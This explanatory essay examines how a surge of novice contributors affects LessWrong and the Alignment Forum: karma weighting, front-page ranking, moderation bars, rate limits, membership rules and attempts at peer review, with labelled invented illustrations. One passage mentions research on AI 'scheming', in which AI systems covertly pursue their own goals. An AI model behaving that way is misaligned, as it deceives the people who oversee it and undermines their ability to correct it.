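# How a large inflow of novice research affects alignment forums and the reliability of the field's knowledge

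## What the question is and how it can be measured

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act according to human values. Researchers work in AI companies, non-profits and universities, and their output ranges from mathematical models of agents to experiments on large language models (LLMs), which can draft text and run research tasks.

Much alignment research appears first on a web forum and only later, or never, in a journal. Since 2022, many newcomers have started contributing. Some come through training programmes, which are courses, camps or fellowships that usually supply a mentor and a project. Applications to one of them, MATS, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Others simply open an account and post. Most newcomers publish short write-ups, which are public accounts of small projects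 that appear as forum posts, workshop papers or preprints. The question is how a large volume of this novice research affects the forums' readers, the findings that other researchers build on, and the experienced people who have to check it. A novice here is anyone in roughly their first two years in the field, regardless of age or ability, so the term includes a physics professor who took up alignment last spring.

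### The two forums

LessWrong began in 2009 as a public forum about reasoning and decision-making, and AI has become one of its main subjects. Anyone can register, but moderators check new users' first contributions before they go live. The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for alignment researchers. The two sites share a database, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, but only approved members can post to the Alignment Forum without review. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, it had about 50 to 100 approved members in 2021, and any of them could promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. A commenter under the FAQ said the forum aimed to let researchers trust that everything they read there would interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives" (good posts left out).

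The forums matter so much because few people in the field wait for formal peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Conference reviewers are unpaid, and some of them have ChatGPT do the reviewing. Other alignment work doesn't suit machine learning conferences, as *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* pointed out, and authors who posted it only to a preprint server or the Alignment Forum could find it very hard to get deep feedback. The April 2026 post *An alignment journal* found the research still scattered over several venues, none of them canonical. In October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that a dedicated journal with paid reviewers was open for submissions. Until then, readers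 did much of the sorting that referees do elsewhere, through votes and comments. The AI Alignment Forum team even described readers' ratings as "peer review", with the quotation marks in the original.

### Karma and the front page

Karma is the score that a post or a user receives from readers' votes, and users with more karma can cast votes that count for more. On the scale in LessWrong's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote adds one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, adds one point for a new user, 6 for a user with 1,000 karma, 10 for one with 25,000 and at most 16. A post's 20 points could therefore come from twenty new users or from strong votes by two users with 25,000 karma. One commenter there recalled that the weighting was partly meant to keep surges of new users from overwhelming the site and its culture. Another mentioned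 that authors strong-upvote their own posts by default, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points, while a new user's starts at 1.

Karma affects how many readers a post gets because the front page's basic list ranks posts by karma, discounted as they age, much as the technology site Hacker News does. Users can raise or lower whole topics. The team chose default settings that favour posts on rationality and "world modeling" when, as *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* put it, "it seemed like AI content was going to eat everything". An AI post therefore needs more karma than a rationality post to hold the same place.

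Under changes made in the same announcement, half of a logged-in reader's list now comes from the basic ranking and half from a recommendation engine. The team required the engine to draw half its picks from posts more than a year old and only a fifth from the past month. With those quotas, about six in ten slots overall go to recent posts. (The team has also put an optional scrolling feed into beta, described in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*.) Because the list is short, tripling the number of new posts would not triple the number a front-page reader sees. More posts would compete for each slot, and a lot would then depend on whether karma selects the right ones.

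### Why newcomers publish small write-ups

The usual advice to beginners in interpretability, the branch of the field that studies what goes on inside AI models, is to spend at most a month learning the basics and then start doing research. They begin with projects of one to five days, move on to sprints of a week or two, and write up the sprints that went well. Part of the reason for writing them up is practice, and authors often notice a missing experiment while writing.

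People also post to get feedback, especially if they have no supervisor nearby. The AI Alignment Forum team told beginners to read four introductory series, then write up their thoughts on LessWrong to get responses. It gave the same advice to anyone who hoped to become a member.

A finished public project can also help someone get a job. Employers with many applicants they don't know have little information to judge them by, and a finished project is hard to fake. It can help even people who have no doctorate or contacts in the field.

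Finally, a forum post is an easy way to publish a negative result. Conference reviewers may have no interest in a technique that failed on a small model, but the result is useful to someone about to spend two weeks on the same idea. This reason for posting is in tension with the one about jobs, because someone writing for a hiring manager has a motive to make a doubtful result look positive, despite the advice to report failures honestly.

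### Signal-to-noise, weak findings and reviewer attention

People who complain about the inflow often run three effects together. They need different evidence, and one can get worse while another improves.

Signal-to-noise is the share of what a reader sees that is worth the time spent on it. A blind test would give good evidence. Experienced readers would judge which posts were worth their time in random samples of what the front page displayed in two different years, with names and scores removed. The number of posts is a poor substitute, since a post that nobody sees takes up almost none of readers' time. Median karma is a closer measure, but it can rise because the site has more voters, and it favours authors who start with a strong vote of their own. It also hides disagreement. On the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, *Forum karma overrates some posts* noted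 that 50 votes up and 30 down give the same score as 20 up and none down, if all votes have equal weight.

Votes also don't separate substance from a catchy title. When LessWrong's developers first tried their recommendation engine, readers clicked 20 to 30% more often than a control group. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* attributes the gain to clickbait. The developers hoped votes would correct for this, but readers voted rarely, and they voted on the clickbait at least as much as on newer posts.

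A weak finding is a published result that its own evidence does not support, or that fails when others test it. It does most of its harm when other people build on it, so measuring that harm requires both re-examining the finding and reading the later work that cites it to see whether that work depends on it. The reading should ideally include work that appeared after the failure became public. Citation counts do not separate reliance from criticism or courtesy, and they usually miss links between forum posts. Acceptance rates are an even poorer measure of soundness. If submissions to a conference double while the number of places stays the same, the rate halves, even if the typical paper is as good as before.

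Any measurement also has to compare novices with established researchers, who produce weak findings too. For example, Transformer describes a critique of research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. The critics warned of confirmation bias and groupthink, and they attributed most of the papers to a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community.

Reviewer attention is the limited time that experienced people can give to reading, checking and answering others' work. *An alignment journal*, the first announcement of the new journal, called peer review a public good in short supply, because it uses up scarce researcher time and individual reviewers have little incentive to provide it. Direct evidence would be logs of hours, the length of queues, the wait for a first expert reply and, above all, what reviewers stopped doing to keep up. Comment counts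 are a weak proxy, because a post may get no comments either because it was poor or because nobody qualified had time to respond.

Strain is sometimes visible when a platform restricts submissions. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, and its director, Cohen (2026), said this was partly to relieve the moderators. The pause is good evidence of overload but not evidence about novices, since it was based on topic and applied to professors as well.

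Job placements, the figure training programmes most like to cite, measure none of the three effects. A placement shows that an employer wanted the person, but not what that person would have done without the programme or how many hours a mentor put in. Placements are still relevant to reviewer attention in the longer run, because a novice who stays in the field can become a reviewer. Experienced people may therefore recover, in a few years, some of the time they now spend on beginners.

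### Dilution or more tries

One expectation is that more newcomers will dilute the quality of the forums, because the number of posts grows faster than the number of experienced readers and beginners have not read enough to know what others have already done. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies language software, complained to the publication Transformer that the recent wave of interpretability trainees tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. On this view, even competent novice work can be a burden, because someone has to read it closely to find out that it adds nothing.

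The opposite expectation is based on the fact that nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so more people means more attempts, more people willing to rerun others' experiments, and a larger chance of a rare excellent result. The same Transformer article gives this view some support, because its main criticism of the field is that a small, homogeneous community crowds into a few clusters of research and gets too little outside scrutiny. Newcomers might supply some of that scrutiny, but only if they don't all crowd into the same clusters.

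The two sides can look at the same figures and both be right, because a falling average is compatible with a rising total. Suppose that established researchers publish 100 posts a year and 20 are good. Newcomers then add 300 posts, of which 15 are good. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Established researchers only | With newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 400 |
| Good posts | 20 | 35 |
| Share that is good | 20% | 8.75% |
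| Good posts among 50 picked at random | 10 | about 4 |
| Checking time per good post, at 20 minutes a post | 100 minutes | about 229 minutes |

The field has 75% more good work, but a reader who picks posts at random finds less than half as much of it as before. A reader with a perfect filter would open the 35 good posts and be better off than before. Karma falls between a random pick and a perfect filter, so how well it sorts posts is one of the main things the disagreement depends on.

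The gain from newcomers' posts is easier to cancel when only excellent posts count. Suppose one established post in 100 is excellent and one newcomer post in 1,000. Adding 300 newcomer posts a year then raises the expected number of excellent posts from 1 to 1.3, and the chance of getting at least one from about 63% to about 73%. But checking the extra posts takes 100 hours of experienced people's time. If those hours come out of their own research, their output would have to fall by 75% to cancel the gain of 15 good posts, but only by 30% to cancel the gain in excellent ones. Someone who cares mainly about breakthroughs therefore has more reason to worry about reviewers' attention than someone who is counting decent posts.

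These estimates are sensitive to the guess about how often newcomers write excellent posts. If one in 300 of their posts were excellent, newcomers would double the expected number of excellent posts. That rate is also the hardest thing to measure, because excellent posts are so rare that a year or two of data may contain hardly any. The table also leaves out replication. A beginner's post showing that a popular result does not hold up may be dull but very useful to the field.

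The average and the best can also differ within one person's work. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once ran a blogging experiment whose posts he describes as "deliberately not quality controlled", and he is very happy with how some of them came out. The typical post would be a poor measure of that experiment's value.

### Three kinds of inflow

"Newcomers" covers two groups of people, and counts of new posts also include machine-generated text. Trained novices have passed a selection process and worked with a mentor, who spends time checking some of their work before they publish. A respected mentor's name on a paper may also help a weak finding spread. Untrained newcomers arrive on their own, and their posts take up the time of moderators and anyone who volunteers comments. A post that a moderator rejects still takes reviewer time but doesn't affect what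 ordinary readers see.

Text written by LLMs is different because it takes so little effort to produce. LessWrong's 2026 policy, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, counts a passage as LLM output if a model wrote or substantially revised it, even if a person edited it afterwards. Light edits by a model do not count, nor does research help if the author writes the words. Authors must put LLM output in marked blocks, and a new user's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists largely of such blocks. The policy's main argument is that readers take a sentence as testimony about what its author thinks. A commenter added that writing something oneself is a "proof-of-work", which LLMs reduce or destroy. Reviewers could once infer from a long, careful-looking post that somebody had spent days on it, but that inference may no longer hold.

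This third inflow overlaps with the other two, and with work by people who are not new to the field. In a comment on the announcement, Nanda objected that the rules as written seemed to cover several of his widely read posts, because he dictates his drafts, has an LLM tidy them and then edits the result. The moderators replied that the four posts he listed were fine, and LessWrong's own detector had scored each of them at zero. A beginner in a training programme may work the same way. The number of machine-written submissions therefore does not measure the number of novices, and harm from those submissions is not by itself evidence that novices cause harm.

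## The rise of AI posts and new users on LessWrong, 2022 to 2023

AI became LessWrong's main topic during 2022. In spring 2023 a wave of new accounts arrived, and the moderators, who had been approving almost every earnest first post, became more selective. The site's own counts document the change of topic well, but there is much less evidence that the new accounts lowered the quality of posts.

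### Topic counts

Most LessWrong posts have at least one of a few core tags for broad subjects, such as AI, Rationality and World Modeling (explaining how some part of the world works). During 2021 no core tag covered more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the monthly number of AI posts rose sharply, while the numbers for other subjects held roughly steady. By the autumn AI posts often filled almost the whole front page, so posts about rationality were harder to find.

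The rise in AI posts made the site worse for some readers but not for others. Some hid the AI tag but still saw AI posts that nobody had tagged. Others came only for AI and were tired of scrolling past everything else.

The moderators' graph of monthly counts included every post with zero karma or more. AI's share rose further when they raised the karma threshold, so votes weren't pushing the new AI posts down. This is evidence against the view that the extra posts were mostly filler, but only mild evidence, because people who had come for AI could vote too. One commenter who analysed six months of posts put AI's share at only about 25%, so the measured share may depend a good deal on what counts as an AI post.

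AI has remained the largest topic on LessWrong, with 20,017 posts listed by August 2026, compared with 8,043 under World Modeling, 5,966 under Rationality and 4,742 under Practical. These totals cover the site's whole history, and some posts appear under more than one topic. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post by the organisation that runs the site, reports roughly 30,000 additional posts from 2017 to 2024, or about 300 a month.

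Many of the site's activity measures peaked in 2023 and were lower in 2024. The fundraising post attributes the peak largely to ChatGPT and to two widely read pieces by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, one of them in *TIME*. It tentatively attributes some of the fall to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

AI safety became the most frequent topic on the EA Forum from March 2023, even though posts and comments declined that year, according to *EA EDA Looking at Forum Trends across 2023*. A rising share for AI is therefore poor evidence of an inflow unless post counts also rise, as they did on LessWrong in 2022.

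### Why people started posting about AI

The moderators traced the jump to a few events in the spring of 2022. In April, Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a very bleak assessment of humanity's chances, and then a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out around the same time. Many readers were alarmed and wrote posts while working out what they thought. Training programmes such as MATS and Refine had also begun to produce people who worked on alignment full-time.

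Newcomers drawn by alarm would mostly be untrained, while those from the programmes would be trained, and a monthly count doesn't separate the two groups. Individual accounts support both explanations. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth as saying he would not be surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of the "Death With Dignity" post. He based this on occasional conversations with new people. An undergraduate who had posted about AI safety six times in six months, after a single post in the previous four years, attributed the change to funding and internships that hadn't existed before, and said the year's AI news had barely changed their views.

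Other commenters attributed the rise to effective altruism's recruitment efforts, which sent people interested in AI to LessWrong, and to the habit of posting to get noticed by employers. One doubted that DALL-E 2 explained much of the output from established researchers, because they had already expected fast progress.

One commenter came closest to counting the novices by checking who had written recent AI posts. Only about 15% of these writers were also members of the Alignment Forum, which admits few people. The other 85% included several people who worked on AI safety full-time, so not all of them were beginners. An alignment researcher who occasionally read both sites also had the impression that many of the AI posts came from newcomers or people thinking of joining the field. He didn't object, since they needed somewhere to post and get their questions answered.

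### What the moderators saw in spring 2023

The team's main concern shifted from the balance of topics in 2022 to quality by the spring of 2023. Traffic had doubled in a year, and many new users seemed to have come to discuss AI without much interest in the site's standards of argument. One moderator noticed that he was downvoting many more new posts than before. The team expected the problem to get worse, and debated whether figures like these would double or rise fivefold by the end of the year.

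The moderators' sense that quality was declining deserves some weight, because they read submissions that nobody else saw. But it was an impression, formed when they knew which posts came from new accounts and expected a large influx. Their workload is easier to measure. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* reports that they reviewed about 20 posts and comments from newer users every day. The same small team also wrote the site's software.

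Before 2023 the moderators often approved a poor post and then downvoted it themselves. That left the final judgement to readers, but a post that ended at −20 had wasted the time of everyone who opened it and voted it down. It could also keep appearing in searches and on topic pages.

The LessWrong team announced a stricter policy on 4 April 2023. The post had 307 points and 185 comments in *LW Moderation*, the site's index of such announcements. Comments from new users would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. New authors were expected to explain in about three sentences who they were writing for and what their main point was. One moderator compared a first post to an admissions essay. Moderators held posts about AI to a higher standard than others simply because there were so many of them.

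Some proposals came up repeatedly. One was to build an AI that does nothing, which would not stop other people from building AIs that act. Another was to give an AI a benevolent instruction in plain English, without explaining how to make the AI follow it.

A moderator advised people whose AI posts fell short to do about 16 hours of background reading, then spend about four hours thinking seriously. In those four hours they should find one sub-question they couldn't answer, make progress on it, and then write up the result. The moderator thought the team could tell from a post written after that much work whether its author was likely to be a good fit for the field.

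This advice shifts work from reviewers to authors. Twenty hours will put off someone with a passing opinion, but it may also put off an expert from another field who has one good point to make. A commenter with an academic background objected that newcomers who don't know LessWrong's favourite texts often know other relevant things, and that explaining basic ideas to outsiders can expose problems in those ideas. A moderator replied that this works while newcomers are few compared with existing members, but that with too many, half the site would be posts that ignored what the community had already worked out.

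### The accept-or-reject model

Later in April 2023, one of the moderators published the reasoning behind the new bar. It started from a rough scale of quality.

| Level | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | Spam |
| 1 | Written by a human |
| 2 | Largely well written, or at least earnest |
| 3 | Not badly wrong or confused |
| 4 | Beyond beginners' questions |
| 5 | New and interesting |
| 6 | From aspiring researchers and seriously engaged users |
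| 7 | From the very top researchers |

Until then the team had approved everything at level 2 or above. It considered a bar from 3 to 5 and settled for the moment on somewhere between 2.5 and 4. A reader pointed out that level 4 grouped beginners' questions with criticism of basic assumptions by people who fully understand the arguments for them, which can be very valuable. The moderator strongly agreed.

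The model then treats a moderator as a classifier that can only accept or reject posts. Moderators may improve with practice, but at any given time their accuracy is limited, and they can only choose which kind of error to make more often. A higher bar keeps out more weak posts but also turns away more good ones.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the trade. Suppose newcomers submit 100 good posts and 400 weak ones.

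| | Good posts published | Weak posts published | Share that is good | Good posts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 400 | 20% | 0 |
| Lenient filter (passes 90% of good, 20% of weak) | 90 | 80 | 53% | 10 |
| Strict filter (passes 60% of good, 5% of weak) | 60 | 20 | 75% | 40 |

Moving from the lenient filter to the strict one keeps out another 60 weak posts but also rejects another 30 good ones. This is worthwhile only if losing one good post does less harm than publishing two weak ones. Anyone who thinks a few posts by newcomers are extremely valuable will doubt that it does, especially since downvotes can hide a weak post after only a handful of people have read it.

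The moderator also argued that the bar should rise with the number of newcomers. Newcomers share the site with established users, so approving nearly everything lowers the site's overall quality more when more newcomers arrive. The table alone doesn't show this, since its percentages would be the same for 50 submissions or 5,000. Suppose established users publish 200 posts, of which 120 are good (60%). If the moderators accept everything from an inflow of 50 posts, with the same mix as before, the site's share of good posts falls to 52%. If they accept everything from an inflow of 500, it falls to 31%. For the larger inflow, the lenient filter would raise the share to 57% and the strict one to 64%.

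The inflow raised two further concerns. Existing users can teach a site's habits to a few newcomers but may fail to teach them to many at once, a problem Wikipedia also had as it grew. People who had found LessWrong while it was obscure were also likely to suit it, and those who arrived through the news might suit it less. If so, the proportion of good submissions would fall as the number of submissions rose.

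The team also considered separate sections for strict and relaxed standards, which would have let it reject less. It held off, partly because an earlier version of LessWrong had such sections and, in the moderator's view, users had fallen into bad habits about which one to use.

### The public list of rejected posts

Because the moderators knew they would make mistakes and often disagreed among themselves, they began publishing rejected content in May 2023, usually with a reason, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes. The standard reasons include beginner-level AI content, failure to address earlier discussion, muddled reasoning and an introduction that doesn't reveal the point. An author who disagrees can message the team, raise the matter in a monthly open thread or write a post about the policy. The announcement told newcomers to be less nervous about posting, because the worst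 outcome was now a note from a moderator rather than a string of downvotes.

One reader respected the moderators more after looking through the list. The list included an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night. The reader found beginners' questions and long, mediocre stories about AI harder to judge, and would have welcomed them once a month but not every day.

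That was one person's quick look. A blind test on a mix of rejected posts and accepted first posts would show roughly how many good ones the moderators turn away, and anyone could run one using the public list. There are also far more rejected posts to sample now. The moderator Raemon writes in *Raemon's Shortform* that the average rose from less than one a day to about eight, largely because of machine-written text.

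### Rate limits

In June 2023 the team added automatic rate limits, which restrict how often a user can post or comment. Bans had felt so drastic that moderators seldom used them, whereas a rate limit let a user keep trying. The main limits for new and unpopular accounts as of January 2025 are listed below, where "recent karma" means the net score from other people's votes on a user's last 20 posts and comments.

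| Account | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 comments a day and 2 posts a week |
| Total karma of −1 or less | 1 comment a day and 1 post every two weeks |
| The same, with recent karma of −30 from the past month and at least 5 downvoters | 1 comment a week |
| The same, with recent karma of −60 and at least 5 downvoters | 1 post every four weeks |

A single downvote can move an account that starts from zero into the second row. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* acknowledges that this will sometimes be unfair to people who post in good faith, and compares such cases to spam filter mistakes.

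For the harsher limits, the team required several downvoters so that one angry reader couldn't silence anybody. This worked less well than the team had hoped, because a user who writes a lot will collect a few downvoters even if most readers like the comments, and then one strong downvote can be enough to trigger a limit. One user who had run into a limit advised others not to reply to bad comments on their own posts, and to get out of the limit by writing bland comments until the unpopular ones were no longer among their last 20. The designer of the limits agreed with the diagnosis and said the system probably shouldn't have restricted this user. The team later applied the escalating limits only to users with negative total karma.

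A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether these changes improved the site. The rules changed in the year activity peaked, so a better average in 2024 could have come from stricter moderation or a smaller inflow.

### What users say they lost

Moderators almost certainly reject some good posts by unknown authors. The moderator who set out the accept-or-reject model admitted to mistakes that other people had caught, and assumed there were more. It's hard to tell how many from complaints, because authors are poor judges of their own rejected posts. One author, who had proposed a way to measure alignment, lengthened a draft after hearing that it was too simple and shortened it after hearing that it was too complex. The moderator eventually declined to read it closely enough to decide, and the author tried the open thread and got banned. A reader who later looked up the post found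 it scattered and very hard to follow. The case is weak evidence that LessWrong lost a good post, but the exchange clearly took up a lot of both sides' time.

The complaint that people can't find out what they did wrong has better support, because the moderators partly confirmed it. In April 2024 a restricted user posted *What's with all the bans recently*, which listed more than a dozen other restricted users and complained that the team had given no reasons. A moderator said that a new rule flagged people whose unpopular comments had drawn several downvotes from high-karma users. Staff reviewed the flagged accounts and restricted 60% of them, and those users probably saw no explanation when they tried to comment. The moderator added that the rule did not have "an amazing track record so far".

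Oliver Habryka, who heads LessWrong, replied that the site owed explanations to established users but mostly not to new ones. He had spent many hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback and had found that a second or third round rarely helped. Many of the restricted users shared the team's worries about AI, although the user who compiled the list had expected to find that the team was punishing unpopular views on it. The check was informal, but the result is more believable because it came from someone with a grievance.

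Some newcomers preferred the stricter system. One, whose first posts had attracted downvotes and criticism, would rather have had a clear rejection with some friendly advice. In an informal poll, many users preferred a rate limit to having the site show their posts to fewer people.

There is less evidence for the worry that long-standing readers now skip unfamiliar names. Some readers were already skipping AI posts before the rules changed. One commenter wrote in 2022 that there were too many to read, so he read almost none. He said most looked like something he had already thought about, and few cited earlier work. He couldn't tell whether an author had something new to add, was trying to explain an old idea better or had unknowingly reinvented it, so he would "normally just bounce off".

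A reader in that position has good reason to stick to authors they already know, and new authors would then lose readers however good their posts were. But the commenter was describing AI posts in general, not just those by new authors. LessWrong could test whether readers favor familiar authors by comparing how often they open posts by new and established authors in the same front-page position. The commenter proposed expecting every AI post to cite what it builds on and explain what is new. A year later, failing to address earlier discussion was a standard reason for rejecting a first post.

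## The Alignment Forum's membership rule and attempts at peer review

Readers who don't want to sort through LessWrong's AI posts can read the Alignment Forum, where members and moderators choose what appears. A post appears there because someone trusted thought it worth seeing, but nobody has to check whether it is right. Since 2021, several groups have tried to add that check. Authors have mostly been keen, but reviewers have been harder to find.

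### How a post gets in

The forum carries members' own posts and posts promoted from LessWrong, and since August 2021 it has also taken submissions from non-members. The team promised to decide on each submission within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. While a submission is under review, it appears on LessWrong, where the moderators can watch the response. It will probably be accepted if several forum members are already discussing it.

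Membership is much harder to get. The AI Alignment Forum team says that working on alignment professionally isn't enough, even for people who do it very well. Several members first have to be excited about the person's earlier work. *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* describes a more informal process, in which a moderator went through some old applications before an event and approved three or four people. The moderator expected future members to come from promoted comments, events, and researchers whose names they already recognised.

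The membership rule saves busy readers a lot of sorting. It selects posts for interest, since one enthusiastic member can promote a post. In a survey of 34 early users, new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5 and new machine learning research 4.2, where 4 meant wanting such a post every week or two. Clearer explanations of earlier research scored 3.7, so a beginner's good summary had a fair chance of finding readers.

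A newcomer's good post stays on LessWrong if it isn't promoted, but fewer people read it. How often this happens depends on whether members notice the post. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 75 members, each with a 1 in 50 chance of opening a post by an unknown author, and that a fifth of those who open this one would promote it. Its chance of promotion is then about 26%. If a crowded front page halves each member's chance of opening it, its chance of promotion falls to about 14%, even though the standard for promotion hasn't changed. The submission queue helps because the author can ask for a decision.

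An exchange in 2023 suggests that crowding had this effect on some readers. One user complained that decent AI posts on LessWrong were getting lost in the noise, and listed several. Another replied that they were skimming more and reading less by new authors because there had been so many poor posts lately. They had read one of the listed posts and thought it was bad, and the first user then withdrew that example. One reader's habits can't show how many good posts members miss. A better test would be to check how many non-member posts that later did well in LessWrong's yearly review had been promoted within a week or two of appearing.

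### The complaint about membership

An interpretability researcher whom the moderators had turned down published *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). With Owen Shen, the researcher had written a review of the interpretability literature that summarized 70 papers. The review appeared on the Alignment Forum, but a bug prevented the researcher from answering comments there. Three applications for membership got no reply, and the only way to reach the team seemed to be through a personal contact. The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than the review onto the forum.

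The researcher accepted that the bar should be high but wanted the team to publish an acceptance rate or examples of track records that had been good enough. Otherwise, membership based on trust could look like an "old boys' club".

In the comments under that post, a moderator apologised for the poor communication and promised to fix the bug, but defended the rule, saying that members are more like curators than authors because they can promote anybody's work. Nearly all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, so for them the closed membership was "almost the full value-add". The team didn't answer applications, but used them to help decide whom to invite next. It had also considered trial memberships, but these would have taken a lot of moderation, and anyone who failed the trial would have been shut out.

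The moderator estimated that giving feedback on every post and comment would take two or three full-time staff. That justifies not promising feedback to everyone, but it is a weaker reason to leave applicants without an answer, because the moderator was getting only one or two requests a month to promote something and could easily have handled ten times as many. Later that year, the team added a submission queue, where people who ask for an answer get a short one.

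The team had discussed whether this researcher met the bar and decided not to admit them for the time being. The moderator, who didn't know the interpretability literature well, added that the team might have a blind spot there and might later regret the decision. Such blind spots are a more serious problem than slow replies. Gatekeepers who admit people they trust will make more mistakes about work they can't judge, so the good newcomers they miss will often come from other fields. People from other fields are also the most likely to notice when alignment researchers have reinvented something.

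By 2023 the moderators had their own doubts about the forum. One of them recalled that when it started, basically everyone in alignment had read the same set of essays on reasoning. The field had since grown much bigger, and the moderator wished the field had another forum. The team expected to make changes within months, and was considering renaming the Alignment Forum, shutting it down or starting a broader one. But the forum was still running under its old name in 2026, when MacKinlay and colleagues used it to introduce the editors of their new journal.

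### In-depth reviews by volunteers, 2021

Three volunteers, Shimi, Collman and Perret, made the first organised attempt at review. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, they set out to learn what peer review for alignment would look like by reviewing a range of posts in depth. They planned to ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and eventually to write guidelines for an official process. LessWrong's staff supported the project but didn't run it.

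Adam Shimi (2021) asked in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* which posts to cover. Five people answered, and all five suggested at least one of their own posts. John Wentworth listed several of his that he was confident about and wanted people to try to refute. Another author had never received any feedback on the post he suggested. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a post that he considered one of his most important and that had drawn fewer comments than he expected, and the group reviewed it. He also advised starting with the posts that had the most karma, since errors in those would mislead the most people.

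No one who answered offered to write a review, although Shimi hadn't asked for reviewers. The group completed at least two reviews, both of posts whose authors had wanted one. A reader worried that public criticism would discourage people from sharing rough ideas, and urged the group to get authors' permission first. The project never became an official process. In the later discussion about reviewing posts from 2021, a LessWrong moderator said many people still wished the field had more review. The moderator had felt hesitant to create anything official.

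These established authors asked for criticism and didn't get enough. Novices have fewer friends to ask, so they probably did no better. A scheme that depends on three people's spare time also can't grow with the number of posts.

### LessWrong's yearly review

LessWrong runs a yearly review of posts that are at least a year old. Users nominate posts and cast preliminary votes, people review the nominees, and another vote selects the posts that have held up best. The site displays the top fifty or so prominently during the following year.

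Votes have been easier to get than reviews. According to *Review Voting Thread*, halfway through the second yearly review, users had nominated 121 posts and the number of individual nominations had more than doubled, but users had written only 51 reviews, compared with 118 in the first year. Late reviews may have closed part of the gap. The thread was meant to address the shortfall by having users vote on which posts they most wanted reviewed.

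A moderator invited alignment researchers to use the yearly review covering 2021 to test a proper review process. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts. *Review AI Alignment posts…* mentioned Rohin Shah of DeepMind among the people who had wanted more review. Shah replied that his opinion was mixed. He thought that a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused, but that reviewers would have to be better than the authors at spotting confusion. He usually found it useful to have the details checked, but he expected most reviews to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing instead.

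A commenter answered that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from authors, not fewer. Shah agreed that he had overstated the point but still didn't expect the reviewers to catch much.

Shah had already written several technical reviews as comments over about six months, and guessed that they had little value to anyone but the posts' authors. He also gave private feedback on papers. Publishing it might take ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

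If other senior researchers work the same way, the field has more expert review than appears on its forums, and most of it goes to people the experts already know. Newcomers and readers trying to decide whether to believe a paper can't benefit from it.

The yearly review also comes too late to stop a weak finding from spreading. Another participant in the discussion suspected that detailed checks were more useful soon after publication, while a retrospective was better for judging a post's importance. The EA Forum modelled a review of its first decade on LessWrong's, but now describes it in the past tense. LessWrong's review has continued, perhaps because the votes can produce a ranking even when reviews are scarce.

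### Why alignment researchers avoid established venues

A newcomer who wants peer review could submit to a conference or journal, but many people in the field don't. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 about the reasons researchers outside academia give him. According to Transformer, they say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine learning papers, and are too busy. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing.

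A commenter in the discussion of the yearly review also complained that reviewing was slow, with four months counting as a good turnaround. The commenter added that most reviewers at these venues knew little about alignment, so they put in little effort or objected to things that didn't matter.

Slow or poor reviewing is a good reason to avoid a venue, and plenty of academics share these complaints. Lack of practice is a reason to learn. Already having the right colleagues is the weakest reason, because friends tend to share one's assumptions. The same commenter argued that criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use, so researchers will seek out less of it than they need. Relying on colleagues also doesn't help a beginner who has none. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that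 it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet".

Krueger's main criticism was about reputation. LessWrong has endorsed a number of claims without good support, and he wrote that some established academics conclude its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are very confident. That reputation can hurt a sound post by a newcomer. The researcher who complained about membership hadn't wanted the interpretability review to appear only on LessWrong, because academics would take the site for a forum about rationality.

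*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), by the organisers of a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, reports that other academics find alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier work. Some alignment researchers consider academics slow, obsessed with credentials and unable to abandon failed approaches. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms and decided to try combining the two systems.

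### Conference proceedings and paid reviewers

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in 2024, and the organisers published nine of the papers. They got enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and were happy with the quality. But publication took more than eight months, twice the turnaround that alignment researchers were complaining about elsewhere. The organisers had assigned each author two other submissions to review at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. When authors review each other, the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers, but if most authors were novices, most reviewers would be too.

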